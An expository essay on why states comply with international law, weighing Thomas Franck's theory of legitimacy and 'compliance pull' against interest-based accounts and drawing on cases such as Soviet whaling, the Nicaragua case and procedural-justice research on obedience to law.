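# Legitimacy, procedural fairness and compliance pull in international law

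## What compliance and legitimacy mean

International law consists of the rules that states treat as binding on one another. Some of it is custom, meaning practice that states have followed for so long that they regard it as law. Much of the rest is in treaties, written agreements between governments. Treaties multiplied in the twentieth century. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) cites a count of 10,189 treaties and other international agreements that the United States made between 1789 and 1979, 8,955 of them in 1933 or later. No world government or police force enforces these rules.

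Even so, most states follow most of the rules most of the time. In *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988), the legal scholar Thomas Franck called it surprising that nations ever obey international law. He found their obedience more interesting than citizens' obedience to national law, because so little coercion supports it and because states sometimes comply against their short-term interest. Franck attributed this obedience to legitimacy, arguing that a rule pulls states toward compliance when they see it as properly made. There are two main rival explanations. One is that most violations come from unclear rules and weak administrations, so the way to reduce them is through help and persuasion. The other is that states keep promises that demand a lot of them only when they would lose more than they gained by cheating.

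Treaties bind by consent. A state has no duty to join a treaty, but once it joins, it must carry it out, a principle called *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept). Franck argues in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* (1995) that this duty cannot itself rest on an agreement, since a state would need some earlier reason to keep that one. His answer, borrowed from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, is that membership in the community of states brings the community's ground rules with it. Even victors in war seem to want consent. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council insisted that Iraq accept the ceasefire terms.

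Enforcement is rare partly because some state has to pay for it. Military and economic sanctions are, as Chayes and Chayes note, costly, hard to mobilise and of doubtful effect, so governments seldom use them. Consent also makes compliance harder to study. States can stay out of treaties that do not suit them, so some compliance that looks like respect for law may be self-interest that predates the treaty.

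### How much do states comply?

The most famous estimate of compliance comes from the international lawyer Louis Henkin, who wrote in *How Nations Behave* that "almost all nations" keep nearly all of international law and nearly all of their own obligations "almost all of the time". The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato says that if any sentence about international law has stood the test of time, it is this one.

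Chayes and Chayes knew of nobody who had supplied evidence for a general rate of compliance with international law, and they doubted that anyone easily could. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, but respected its borders with Turkey and Jordan throughout. This could count as two violations against two cases of compliance, or as two violations against thousands of days on which Iraq did not invade Turkey. Calculating a general rate requires a list of every occasion on which a state could have broken a rule, and no such list exists.

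Chayes and Chayes make the same complaint about the opposite claim, that states keep their promises only while doing so serves their interests. This claim goes back to Machiavelli and is now held by realists, the scholars who explain world politics by power and interest. Once a realist counts reputation and other states' good behaviour among those interests, almost any act of compliance fits the theory. Chayes and Chayes conclude that both claims are background assumptions, and that a researcher should pick whichever helps with the question at hand. They assume that states lean toward complying.

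This objection defeats the sweeping claim but not narrower ones. For example, if a treaty requires its members to file a report by a certain date, anyone can measure compliance by counting the reports filed on time.

### Compliance and effectiveness

Most researchers use "compliance" to mean conduct that matches what a rule requires, whatever the reason for it. *The Concept of Compliance as a Function of Competing Conceptions* challenges this definition because it assumes one particular theory of law, that law is a body of rules. The objection is fair, but the definition lets researchers count how often states comply, and it separates what states do from why they do it.

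Effectiveness is how far a rule solves the problem it was made for. Chayes and Chayes use whaling to show how this differs from compliance. Fifteen governments signed a convention in 1946 to regulate whaling, and a new International Whaling Commission set catch quotas. They write that the parties complied fully with the quotas, but that the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high.

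The lesson is sound and the limits were indeed too high, but the parties did not fully comply with them. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014), say it became increasingly obvious to objective observers within the commission's first decade that the limits were too high, and the Australian Antarctic Program's *Whaling* describes a system that barely reduced the kill from its pre-war level. The Soviet Union, which had signed the convention, began a secret campaign of illegal whaling in 1948 and continued it for about three decades. From declassified industry reports and interviews with former whalers, Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and hid 178,726 of them from the commission. In the Antarctic, the fleets reported killing 2,710 humpback whales but actually killed 48,721. None of this became public until after the Cold War.

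Both weak whaling rules and violations of them harmed whales. A Soviet compliance rate calculated in 1965 from the official reports would have been respectable but false. High compliance can mislead even when the reports are honest, since states will comply perfectly with a treaty that requires only what they would have done anyway.

### Three reasons to obey

In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd sorts the reasons for obeying a rule into coercion, self-interest and legitimacy. He applies them to the rule that states leave each other's territory alone, which nearly every state follows nearly all the time.

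Coercion works through fear of punishment by someone stronger. When a rule rests mainly on coercion, Hurd expects heavy spending on surveillance and little compliance when the enforcer isn't watching. His example is the border between Iran and Iraq, which shifted with the military balance through the 1970s and 1980s. Some of the shifts were made by treaty, but he regards those treaties as records of that balance.

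A self-interested actor complies with a rule only as long as it calculates that doing so benefits it. Two countries that trade heavily may respect each other's borders because a war would cut the trade, or a government may keep its word because a good reputation helps in the next negotiation. Coercion is hard to distinguish from self-interest because a coerced actor makes the same kind of calculation. For example, a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 100 deters only violations worth less than 10. Hurd distinguishes the two by their effect on the actor, since coercion leaves it worse off than it was before the threat, while a self-interested actor is better off complying than taking any other available option.

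Legitimacy works through the actor's belief that a rule ought to be obeyed. The actor has absorbed the rule so fully that only breaking it would take special thought. Hurd's evidence is that many borders have no serious defence, including those of Western Europe, which armies fought over for centuries. If force alone held borders in place, weak states should vanish often, but he finds that conquest eliminated only one, South Vietnam, between 1945 and the time he wrote.

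A state complies voluntarily when neither force nor the threat of a penalty makes it comply. It may do so out of self-interest or because it considers the rule legitimate. For example, a state that follows a trade rule because it profits from it complies voluntarily, even if it has no opinion on whether the rule is fair.

### Why conduct rarely shows the motive

An undefended border looks the same whatever the reason it stays peaceful. Hurd infers legitimacy by elimination. He argues that armies cannot explain the peace and that foreign ministries do not routinely calculate whether invading a neighbour would benefit them, so states must believe the border is legitimate.

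That last step is too quick. Chayes and Chayes argue that states skip the calculation because decisions take time and staff, and bureaucracies save both by following whatever rule is already in force. Thomas (2013), in *The Concept of Legitimacy and International Law*, treats habit, coercion and self-interest as separate explanations that must be distinguished from legitimacy. A ministry that never discusses invading its neighbour may think the border rightful, or it may never have had reason to raise the subject. Hurd's argument seriously weakens the idea that force maintains most borders, but it does much less to rule out habit, or an interest so settled that nobody recalculates it.

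A state may also have mixed motives for complying. In 1987 the US State Department opposed a bill that would have let American courts try certain foreign diplomats and consular staff for violent crimes. As Franck records in *Legitimacy in the International System*, the department said that the law would put the United States in breach of its international obligations and would invite harmful action in return. The department's conduct does not show whether duty or self-interest was decisive, or whether either would have been enough alone.

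Hurd goes through the other ways of getting at motive and finds a hole in each:

- Compliance rates say nothing about reasons. He asks what anyone could conclude from learning that states follow some rule 70 percent of the time, or 98 percent.
- Leaders' own explanations lean one way or the other, since a leader may want to look like a good international citizen or like a hard-headed operator.
- Excuses are more promising. A government that breaks a rule and then argues that it stayed within the rule is paying the rule some respect, though lip service is cheap.
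- When other powers come to the defence of a threatened institution, they may think it legitimate, or they may have been bribed or frightened into helping.

In Soviet whaling, the excuses for illegal catches differed greatly from the real motive. According to Ivashchenko and Clapham, Soviet scientists and whalers who asked about these catches were typically told that their country had come late to whaling, after others had already killed far more, and that everyone else was cheating too. Both excuses appeal to fairness. But the fleets' internal reports show that the state plan set production targets that legal catches could not meet, and that crews who met them earned bonuses of 25 to 60 percent of their salary.

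Hurd concedes that none of his methods is conclusive, but he thinks Chayes and Chayes give up too early when they say that no calculation could ever settle why a state complied. If the motives differ, they should have different effects, and his account suggests what these might be. A state that obeys out of fear should stop when nobody is watching, and one that obeys out of interest should stop when the payoffs change. A state that obeys because it believes the rule is legitimate should keep obeying in both cases, at least for a while.

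### Belief, merit and fairness

Hurd defines legitimacy as an actor's belief that a rule or institution ought to be obeyed. (He assumes for convenience that a state can hold a belief much as a person does.) Whether a rule actually deserves obedience is a separate question of normative legitimacy. Governments may revere an unjust rule or ignore an excellent one. Only the belief helps explain their conduct, because a rule's merit cannot influence governments that don't notice it.

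Lawyers often use "legitimacy" in a different sense. Thomas distinguishes legal legitimacy, roughly validity under the law, from moral and social legitimacy. An independent commission relied on the difference between law and morality when it judged NATO's bombing in Kosovo "illegal but legitimate". Some eminent international lawyers would rather drop the word because, in Thomas's summary, it is vague and politicians use it to justify their own preferences. That is a good reason to say which sense one means, but it gives little reason to stop studying belief in legitimacy.

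A more serious objection comes from sociology. In *The Work of Legitimacy*, Eyal and Fu (2025) argue that belief is a weak foundation for a theory of obedience because it is hard to observe and can change from one day to the next. Even Max Weber, who made belief in legitimacy central to the study of authority, allowed that people also submit out of opportunism, material interest or helplessness. Eyal and Fu also argue that the psychologist Tom Tyler's account is circular. Tyler holds that people see an authority as legitimate because they experience it as fair, but Eyal and Fu reply that "fair" and "legitimate" mean nearly the same thing here. They would instead study the work that officials do to make commands defensible.

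The charge of circularity applies to any study that asks the same people, in one questionnaire, whether a rule is fair and whether it is legitimate, and then reports that the answers agree. It also applies to a study of states that infers belief in a rule's legitimacy from obedience and then uses that belief to explain the obedience. It does not apply when researchers vary the procedure itself, for instance by changing who gets a vote, and then record what people do.

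Fairness has two parts. Procedural fairness concerns how a rule is made and applied: whether those affected have a say, whether decision-makers are impartial and give reasons, and whether the rule treats everyone alike. Distributive fairness concerns who bears the burdens and who gets the benefits. Franck divides fairness into legitimacy and distributive justice. His idea of legitimacy is close to procedural fairness. It is the quality that leads people to think a rule is fair because it was made and is applied through the right process. He traces that quality to four properties of rules, including the clarity of their text.

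Procedural fairness and justice can conflict. A whaling commission might hear every member, publish its reasons and inspect every fleet in the same way, then divide the catch according to past tonnage. A country that started whaling late could accept every step of that procedure and still call the result unfair. Franck expects this tension because a community wants both the order that settled procedure protects and the change that people seek through claims of justice.

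The question for the theory of legitimacy is therefore whether believing a rule is fair changes what a state does, beyond what its interests already explain. Hurd would say it makes no sense to test this by looking for states that obey a legitimate rule against their own interests, because a state that has absorbed a rule has also changed its mind about what its interests are. The test is possible only if "interests" means things an observer could have written down before the rule existed, such as money, territory, security and the likely consequences of getting caught.

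## Franck's theory of compliance pull

Franck's theory is the best-known account of how believing a rule is fair might change a state's behavior. He set it out in *Legitimacy in the International System*, expanded it into a book, *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), and revised it in 1995. He used the term "compliance pull" for the pressure to obey that a rule exerts because states see it as legitimate.

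Franck names four properties of a rule that affect how often governments obey it. Determinacy is how clear the text makes the rule's requirements. Symbolic validation comes from signs of the rule's authority, such as ritual, pedigree and age. Coherence means that the rule treats like cases alike and fits the principles behind other rules. Adherence is the rule's connection to the accepted higher rules about rule-making. According to the theory, the more of these properties a rule has, the more governments will believe that it came from the right process, and so the more often they will obey it.

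### Determinacy

Franck illustrates determinacy with two definitions of the continental shelf, the stretch of seabed whose oil, gas and minerals belong to the coastal state. A 1958 convention put the edge of the shelf at a water depth of 200 metres, or farther out wherever the depth allowed exploitation of the seabed's resources. As drilling equipment improved, a country could argue that its shelf had grown. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea replaced this definition with measurements. The shelf now runs to the outer edge of the continental margin, or to 200 nautical miles from the coast if the margin is narrower. For wide margins, the convention uses a test based on the thickness of sedimentary rock and sets caps, one of which lies 100 nautical miles beyond the 2,500-metre depth line.

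The 1982 text is much harder to read but settles far more. In Franck's view, the 1958 negotiators had in a sense made no rule at all. They had covered their disagreements with a formula and left later negotiators and courts to decide what it meant. He grants that this vagueness usefully let the law adapt to new technology.

Clear rules affect how governments behave by removing excuses for disobedience. Few governments want to be seen breaking a rule that everyone recognises, so a government that dislikes a rule will often reinterpret it, which is easy when the text is vague. If the text is precise, the government must either obey the rule or break it openly, and Franck expects many governments to obey to avoid the disgrace.

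Franck's main example is Nicaragua's 1984 case against the United States in the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, over American attacks that included the mining of its harbours. The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction subject to the Connally reservation, which excluded "domestic" matters and allowed the United States to decide what was domestic. On its face, this let Washington end the case by declaring the mining a domestic matter, but its lawyers never tried. They argued instead that the dispute was already before other international bodies, that it was political and not legal, and that Nicaragua had never properly accepted the Court's jurisdiction. All of these arguments left the decision to the judges, who rejected every one. Franck thinks the lawyers avoided the reservation because the meaning of "domestic" was so clear that no lawyer would want to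 tell fifteen judges it covered bombing another country's harbours.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The clear wording defeated one excuse in court, but the mining had already happened, and the Court's authority did not restrain the United States for long. After losing on jurisdiction, the United States announced in January 1985 that the case was an "inherently political problem" unsuited to judges and took no further part. It lost on the merits in 1986, rejected the judgment, and vetoed a Security Council resolution that called for compliance.

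Even the lawyers' restraint has other explanations. An advocate who makes one ridiculous argument loses credibility for all the others. Franck had also argued, in an essay cited in *Legitimacy in the International System*, that the reservation carried an implied duty of good faith. If so, the reservation never offered a complete escape. He uses the lawyers' silence as evidence for both that duty and the power of a clear word, although either alone could explain it.

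A more general difficulty is that a government obeying a rule to avoid disgrace is protecting its reputation, which counts as self-interest under Hurd's classification. Determinacy could therefore increase compliance even if no government believed that the rule was legitimate.

Precision can also produce results that people refuse to accept. A 1970 convention obliges states to prosecute hijackers or hand them over. An East German hijacked a Polish airliner to West Berlin, where an American judge tried him before a jury of West Berliners. The jury acquitted him of hijacking and convicted him only of taking a hostage, and the judge sentenced him to the nine months he had already served. The prosecution met the convention's terms, but Franck thought such a jury could add an unwritten exception to a simple rule.

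### Symbolic validation

Franck thinks that governments, like people, recognise authority partly by its signs. Ritual, pedigree and age mark a rule as part of a larger order, so a government may hesitate to break it for fear of weakening the rest of that order.

His example is the blue helmets of UN peacekeepers. At the time he wrote, UN forces or observers had stood between hostile armies in Kashmir, the Golan Heights, Cyprus, Lebanon and Croatia, and between Iran and Iraq. They carried light weapons or none and could not have defended themselves if fighting had resumed. Stronger armies usually left them alone anyway, and Franck attributes this to the authority that the helmets and armbands represent.

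The UN has mostly sent peacekeepers to places where the fighters had already agreed to stop. A calm border with peacekeepers on it may therefore reflect a selection effect, in which the choice of where to send them creates a misleading correlation. Franck partly concedes this when he writes that the symbol loses value if the UN places its forces between enemies who have not yet decided to stop fighting. Events in Bosnia proved him right in the year his book appeared, when Bosnian Serb forces took hundreds of UN peacekeepers hostage and then overran Srebrenica, which the UN had declared a safe area.

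Age can similarly give a rule a strong pull, even if the rule is unjust. Franck compares old rules to the beams of an old house, which people leave in place because the roof may rest on them. Diplomatic immunity, which protects envoys from arrest and prosecution, is one of the oldest rules in international law. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979 with the Iranian government's encouragement, Iran cited the embassy's past help to SAVAK, the former Shah's brutal secret police. Neither the Security Council nor the Court accepted this as an excuse for the seizure. Franck notes that immunity also holds against milder complaints. A landlord whose diplomat tenant doesn't pay the rent cannot have the immunity set aside, though many host countries have procedures for raising the debt with the tenant's government.

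The Tehran case shows how other states defend an old rule, but it counts against Franck on whether the rule exerts a compliance pull on the state that breaks it. Iran ignored the Court's order to free the hostages and released them only in January 1981, as part of a deal that unfroze Iranian money. The governments that defended the rule also had an obvious interest in it, since they all had diplomats abroad whom a host government could seize.

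### Coherence

As an example of an incoherent rule, Franck imagines a debt relief plan for poor countries that forgives every loan to countries whose names begin with the letters A to M and none to the others. Nobody would accept it, because the alphabet has nothing to do with debt and no other body of law uses it to hand out benefits. Franck takes the point from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who calls such arrangements checkerboards. Dworkin writes that even if he thought it wrong to hold manufacturers liable for accidents that were not their fault, he would rather the law covered the makers of both cars and washing machines than only one of them.

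Treating like cases alike still leaves room for exceptions. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 treaty on world trade, forbids members to give a trade benefit to some partners and withhold it from others. Franck says that applying this rule without exception would have hurt the prospects of some fifty less developed members. In 1979 the members agreed that rich countries could temporarily give better terms to goods from poor ones. Franck considers this apparent departure from equal treatment coherent because it serves the treaty's purpose of increasing trade for everyone, and because many other rules draw the same line between rich and poor countries, such as the one setting lower UN membership dues for the least developed states.

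With these examples, Franck shows convincingly why people would call one arrangement arbitrary and the other principled, but he doesn't show that any government complied more because a rule was coherent. The debt plan is imaginary, so no state ever obeyed or defied it. The trade preferences are a permission, and a government cannot violate a permission by declining to use it.

The debt plan example also cannot separate coherence from justice. The plan would leave a desperately poor country with all its debts while forgiving a richer one, so people would object to the outcome even if they had no view about legal principles. Franck himself says that both criticisms lead to the same conclusion here.

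### Adherence

A tax law carries weight in most countries partly because a legislature passed it as the constitution prescribes. International law has no single written constitution, but Franck argues that it has an equivalent set of higher rules. Under these rules, states are legally equal, they are bound by their treaties and by established custom, and a treaty authorising genocide would be void. An ordinary rule, such as the one that lets a state's territorial sea extend twelve nautical miles from its coast, gains legitimacy from its connection to these higher rules. Two states may still have a workable bargain without that connection, but Franck expects it to have less pull towards compliance.

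Franck explains how this affects states' conduct less fully than he does for determinacy. The idea seems to be that states owe their rights, including the right to make treaties, to their membership of a community with rules, so a government that breaks a rule made in the accepted way damages something it depends on. Diplomats draft as though the way a rule is made matters. Security Council resolutions usually begin by reciting the articles of the UN Charter that give the Council its powers, along with its earlier resolutions on the subject.

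Franck's best case for adherence concerns the Palestine Liberation Organization, which had an observer mission at the UN in New York. In 1987 Congress passed a law that required the mission to close, which conflicted with a 1947 treaty between the United States and the UN. The International Court of Justice advised unanimously in April 1988 that the United States had to submit the dispute to arbitration, since a state cannot use its own legislation to escape a treaty. Two months later a federal court in New York held that Congress had not clearly meant to override the treaty, and the mission stayed open. Unlike in the Nicaragua case, American conduct in the end matched the treaty. But that result came from an American court applying American principles of interpretation, after the executive branch had sued to close the mission.

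### Legitimacy against justice

In his 1990 book, Franck explained compliance through legitimacy and left justice to a closing chapter, titled "Why Not Justice?". By 1995 he treated fairness as having two parts, legitimacy and distributive justice.

Justice and determinacy conflict when negotiators try to write justice into a text. Suppose a government takes over a foreign company's oilfield. A treaty could fix the compensation by formula, which would be clear but might be too harsh on a poor country. Or it could require "fair" compensation, which would be less determinate because everyone could argue about what is just. *Legitimacy in the International System* describes how states at the UN agreed that they should pay compensation but disagreed about how much. One General Assembly resolution called for "appropriate" compensation, and a later one affirmed that each state could determine the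 amount itself.

Judges face the same choice. A court that bends a rigid rule to reach a just result may seem to impose its own morality, but Franck thinks a court that keeps producing plainly unjust results also loses respect. He offers no formula for resolving this conflict, which courts and governments have to manage by giving persuasive reasons. His model is the trade preferences for poor countries, which combine a general rule with an exception that follows its own principle.

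The revision makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. Franck calls legitimacy and justice independent variables, but they are not independent if unjust results damage people's belief that a court followed the right process. A researcher who found low compliance with an unjust rule could not then say whether the injustice itself or a loss of legitimacy was responsible. The revision also lets the theory accommodate opposite outcomes. Legitimacy prevails when a rigid old rule survives a strong complaint of injustice, as in Tehran, and justice prevails when states relax a rule to help the poor, but Franck gives no way to predict which will happen.

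Franck claims that appeals to fairness work. He writes that diplomats who make them rarely get a blank stare or are asked what fairness has to do with the matter. That is probably true, but it shows only that diplomats share a vocabulary. Franck relies on Tyler's research on why Americans obey the law as evidence that fairness changes conduct, and he assumes that its findings about people also apply to states.

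### Does the theory explain or only relabel?

The most serious charge against Franck is circularity. Thomas quotes the working definition from the 1990 book, which describes legitimacy as a property of a rule that "itself exerts a pull toward compliance" because of what its addressees believe about its origins. A legitimate rule therefore has compliance pull by definition. If states ignored a rule, Franck could say that it had never been very legitimate, so no evidence could count against his theory.

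Franck's four properties give researchers a way to test his theory without inferring legitimacy from compliance. They can read a treaty, look up its age and check who adopted it without knowing whether anyone obeys it. If the properties then predict compliance, the theory has explained something. This method works well for determinacy and reasonably well for symbolic validation and coherence, but badly for adherence, at least at the top of the hierarchy of rules. Franck writes that the only evidence for the ultimate rules is that states habitually follow them and courts apply them. A researcher who identifies these rules by habitual obedience cannot then use them to explain that obedience.

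Franck says that measuring a rule's legitimacy is more than a theoretical exercise, but he provides no scale for any of the properties that confer legitimacy and no weights for combining them. Without weights, a writer cannot rank an old, vague rule against a new, precise one. Every rule also has at least one of the properties to some degree, so a writer who already knows that states obeyed a rule can always find a property to credit.

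His examples are also weak because nearly all of them start from conduct that looks like respect for a rule and infer a property of the rule from it. In *Power and Governance in a Partially Globalized World*, the political scientist Keohane (2002) warns that conduct can match a rule most of the time without the rule having caused it, and he finds the evidence for approaches such as Franck's intriguing but ambiguous. The Nicaragua, Tehran and peacekeeping cases show that states care how their conduct looks when judged against a rule, but none isolates the effect of legitimacy from that of reputation or ordinary interest.

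### Objections from other lawyers

A reader of the 1988 article raised a different objection in a letter that the *American Journal of International Law* printed in 1989. He thought it valuable to study legitimacy as an alternative to coercion, but he said that Franck had defined the word wrongly. In his view, a rule is legitimate if it comes from the right process and fits the basic principles of law, whatever governments think of it. If legitimacy were only a perception, he argued, one would test for it by seeing whether states comply, and a legal question would become a sociological one. He also feared that Franck's definition would have a conservative effect. New rules are usually disputed at first, so the definition would class them as illegitimate and encourage governments to wait for others to obey.

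Thomas's distinction between legal, moral and social legitimacy is the best reply to the complaint about definitions. Franck studies social legitimacy, meaning what governments believe, and this does not diminish the other two kinds. Researchers also do not have to infer belief from compliance, since they can score the properties before measuring compliance.

The worry about conservatism is more convincing. Symbolic validation favours older rules, so a just new rule starts at a disadvantage to an unjust old one. Franck might answer that he is describing how governments behave, not recommending it, but he also writes that a legitimate rule is "deserving of validation", which sounds like praise.

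The legal scholar Harold Koh objected in 1997 that Franck leaves out how a rule enters a country's own legal system. A state has no single mind that can judge a rule fair, so its officials, legislators and judges have to adopt the rule, and until they do, its clarity and pedigree may have no effect. Thomas quotes a later summary in which Koh attributes most compliance to this kind of internalisation. The PLO case supports Koh, because a federal judge in New York gave the treaty effect.

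Koh's objection shows that Franck's theory is incomplete, not that it is wrong. A judge needs some reason to give effect to one treaty and not another, and an obvious reason is that the treaty's text is clear and was adopted in the accepted way. Franck's properties may therefore help predict which rules domestic institutions will take up, even if he says too little about how they do so.

### The interest-based account

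In *The Limits of International Law*, Goldsmith and Posner (2005) reject compliance pull altogether. They argue that international law results from states pursuing their interests and does not draw states into complying against those interests. They use repeated games, which model the same parties interacting many times. Suppose that two countries share a fishery and each earns 3 a year while both hold back. A country that overfishes earns 5 this year, but the other then does the same and neither earns anything afterward. Over two years, a country would earn 6 by holding back and 5 by overfishing. Two patient governments will therefore hold back, and an observer might think they are obeying a fishing rule. If new technology or a shift in power made overfishing more profitable than holding back, they would stop complying.

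In *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later*, Goldsmith and Posner (2021) restate why they left any preference for obeying the law out of their model. They argue that explaining compliance by a taste for compliance does not predict when states will obey, though they never claimed that leaders lack such a taste. They also point to agreements that are not legally binding, such as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and parts of the Paris climate agreement. If governments can cooperate through promises with no legal force, it is unclear what legal obligation adds. They suggest that ratifying a treaty may reveal what a country really wants or signal that it is serious, and neither requires anyone to think that the law is legitimate.

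The complaint about a taste for compliance is sound, because a general liking for law cannot explain why states obey some rules more than others. The complaint does not apply to the better version of Franck's theory, which relies on four properties that vary from rule to rule. These could explain the differences in compliance, provided that researchers measure them in advance. Non-binding agreements also fit the theory better than they seem to, because they too can be clear or vague, and even-handed or arbitrary. Franck would expect them to exert less pull than treaties, other things being equal, because they lack the full backing of treaty law.

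Guzman (2006), in *The Promise of International Law*, accepts the assumption that states are rational but disagrees about the limits of law. He argues that rational states value a reputation for keeping their word, which gives them a reason to comply even with agreements among many states. This is a good defence of international law, but it doesn't support Franck's theory because it explains the pull by interest. Reputation is also an unreliable support for compliance. Keohane notes that it protects a promise only if the people who matter learn of the violation and can make the violator worse off for it, and that some governments would rather be known for toughness than for honesty. In peace talks with Britain in 1814, American negotiators cared about their reputation only with European powers. They insisted that taking land from Indian nations, which often meant breaking commitments to them,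 implied no disrespect for boundaries with those powers.

Keohane objected that interest-based theories treat interests as given, when membership of an institution can change them. If interests were fixed, states should break the most demanding rules first. The growing authority of the European Union suggested to him that demanding rules can sometimes become harder to abandon, because firms, officials and voters adapt to them. Legitimacy could therefore shape what governments want, but this argument doesn't show that it does, because trade profits could equally change a country's interests.

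Goldsmith and Posner cite later events as support for their view, including Russia's annexation of Crimea and the US government's disabling of the World Trade Organization's appeals body, though they admit that their book did not predict them. These cases show that legitimacy does not always secure compliance, but Franck claimed only that it makes compliance more likely, and a few violations cannot settle whether it does.

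### Scoring two versions of one rule

The two continental shelf texts show what a real test would involve. The table gives each text an illustrative score of 0, 1 or 2 for each property as of December 1982, when the newer convention opened for signature.

| Property | 1958 text | 1982 text | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | 0 | 2 | The 1958 limit moves with drilling technology, while surveyors can measure the 1982 limit. |
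| Symbolic validation | 1 | 0 | The older text has 24 years of history behind it and the newer one has none. |
| Coherence | 1 | 2 | Both cover all coasts, but under the 1958 text the same seabed can fall outside the shelf one year and inside it the next. |
| Adherence | 2 | 2 | States adopted both by treaty, through accepted procedures. |
| Total | 4 | 6 | |

If all the properties are weighted equally, the 1982 text should have the stronger pull. The ranking reverses if symbolic validation counts for more than three times as much as each of the other properties. Franck gives no reason to prefer either weighting, so anyone testing the theory has to choose the weights before looking at what states did.

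Compliance rates would mislead here because almost no claim can violate the 1958 text. A government that can drill somewhere can say that its shelf extends that far, so compliance with this vague rule would be close to 100 percent. A fair comparison needs a measure that doesn't depend on either text, such as how much seabed a government licenses for drilling beyond a fixed line, or how often it withdraws a claim after a neighbour protests.

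The states being compared would also need similar interests, meaning similar amounts of oil at stake and similar exposure to retaliation. Identical behaviour under both texts would count against determinacy. If the precise text restrained states only where neighbours could see the drilling, reputation would be a better explanation than legitimacy. If rules with higher totals drew no more compliance than rules with lower ones across many such pairs, under weights chosen in advance, the theory as a whole would be wrong.

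Such a test is difficult because negotiators tend to write precise rules where they already agree and vague ones where they don't. The 1958 formula was vague because its drafters disagreed. Better compliance under a clear text might therefore come from the prior agreement rather than the clarity. To rule this out, a researcher needs rules whose wording became precise for reasons unrelated to agreement, or an experiment that assigns the wording at random.

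## Why people accept decisions made by fair procedures

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run laboratory experiments that randomly assign people to different procedures, which researchers cannot do with states and treaties. The psychologists' main finding about procedural fairness, which they usually call "procedural justice", is that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they think the process was fair. The research by Tyler that Franck relies on belongs to this tradition. How far the psychology supports Franck depends on why fair procedures have this effect, and on whether they change conduct as well as opinions.

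### Voice, standing and trust

Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024), in *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?*, take three explanations from social psychology. Fair procedures may give people some control over a decision, show them that they are respected members of a group, or help them guess whether they can trust whoever is in charge. All three explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

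The explanation based on control comes from the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker, who published *Procedural Justice* in 1975. People in a dispute usually have to leave the decision to a judge, but they can keep control over the process, meaning the chance to present their own evidence and arguments. Thibaut and Walker thought people valued this control because it might affect the result. In their mock disputes, both winners and losers thought a hearing was fairer when each side presented its own case than when the judge ran the inquiry.

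People can value a chance to speak even after a decision is final, so control over the outcome does not fully explain why they value it. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a work target. Some students could give their views before the experimenter set the target, some could speak only after hearing that it would not change, and the rest had no say. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, as Thibaut and Walker would expect, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

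Lind and Tyler's 1988 explanation is that people care about their standing in the groups they belong to, and judge it partly by how the group's authorities treat them. People value having an official listen politely even to a hopeless argument, because it shows them respect. On this account, fair treatment should matter most to people who want to belong to the group, and very little to those who don't.

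Kees van den Bos and his colleagues argued that people often cannot tell whether an outcome is fair, because they don't know what others received or whether the person deciding is honest. They do know whether they had a say, so they use that as a clue. In a 1998 experiment, the researchers told some participants that the authority was trustworthy, told others that it was not, and told a third group nothing about it. Having a say changed how people reacted to the outcome only in the third group. Fair procedures may therefore do more to win acceptance from people who know little about an authority than from people with long experience of it.

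These experiments convincingly show that procedure affects what people think of a decision. But most of them recorded ratings of fairness or satisfaction a few minutes later, and a person can call a decision fair and still ignore it.

### Tyler's Chicago study

Tyler studied the question outside the laboratory in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). His interviewers telephoned 1,575 randomly chosen Chicago residents in 1984 and questioned 804 of them again a year later. They asked how often people had broken laws against speeding, illegal parking, littering, disturbing the neighbours with noise, drunk driving and shoplifting. They also asked whether people felt obliged to obey the law, whether they supported the police and courts, whether they thought these offences were morally wrong, and how likely they thought they were to be caught.

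Personal morality was the strongest of these predictors of obedience. Legitimacy had a smaller effect that remained after Tyler allowed for the other predictors, while the perceived risk of getting caught added little. Tyler interviewed the same people again a year later, after many had dealt with the police or the courts, and compared their answers with those from the first round. Those who thought they had received a fair hearing tended to keep a good opinion of the authorities, even when the result went against them.

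Tyler and his followers conclude that fear is overrated as a reason for obeying the law. According to *Obeying the Law in America*, a summary of this research, people obey mainly for ethical reasons. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, add that threats can weaken people's own commitment to rules.

The Chicago results support Franck's argument less than this suggests. Tyler distinguishes between obeying a law because one thinks it is just and obeying it because one thinks the authority behind it has a right to decide. Only the second is legitimacy, and it had the weaker influence on compliance. Someone who never shoplifts because they think stealing is wrong would behave the same way under a government they despised. Legitimacy matters more for rules with little moral content, such as where to park, and a good deal of international law consists of such rules.

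The measurements are also weak because Tyler relied on what people said about their own lawbreaking. A respondent who wants to seem respectable may exaggerate both their respect for the police and their good behaviour, which alone would produce a correlation between legitimacy and compliance.

### Does fair treatment cause compliance?

Many researchers have since repeated Tyler's questions. *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018) pooled 64 studies covering 112,313 people. It found a substantial average correlation, 0.47, between thinking the authorities fair and thinking them legitimate. The correlation with compliance was only 0.14 for legitimacy and 0.10 for perceived fairness. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so legitimacy accounts for about 2 percent of the variation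 in compliance.

Results vary a lot around the averages. In national samples from the 2010 European Social Survey, the correlation between perceived police fairness and compliance ranged from 0.15 in Spain to −0.07 in Ukraine, where people who thought the police were fairer reported slightly less compliance.

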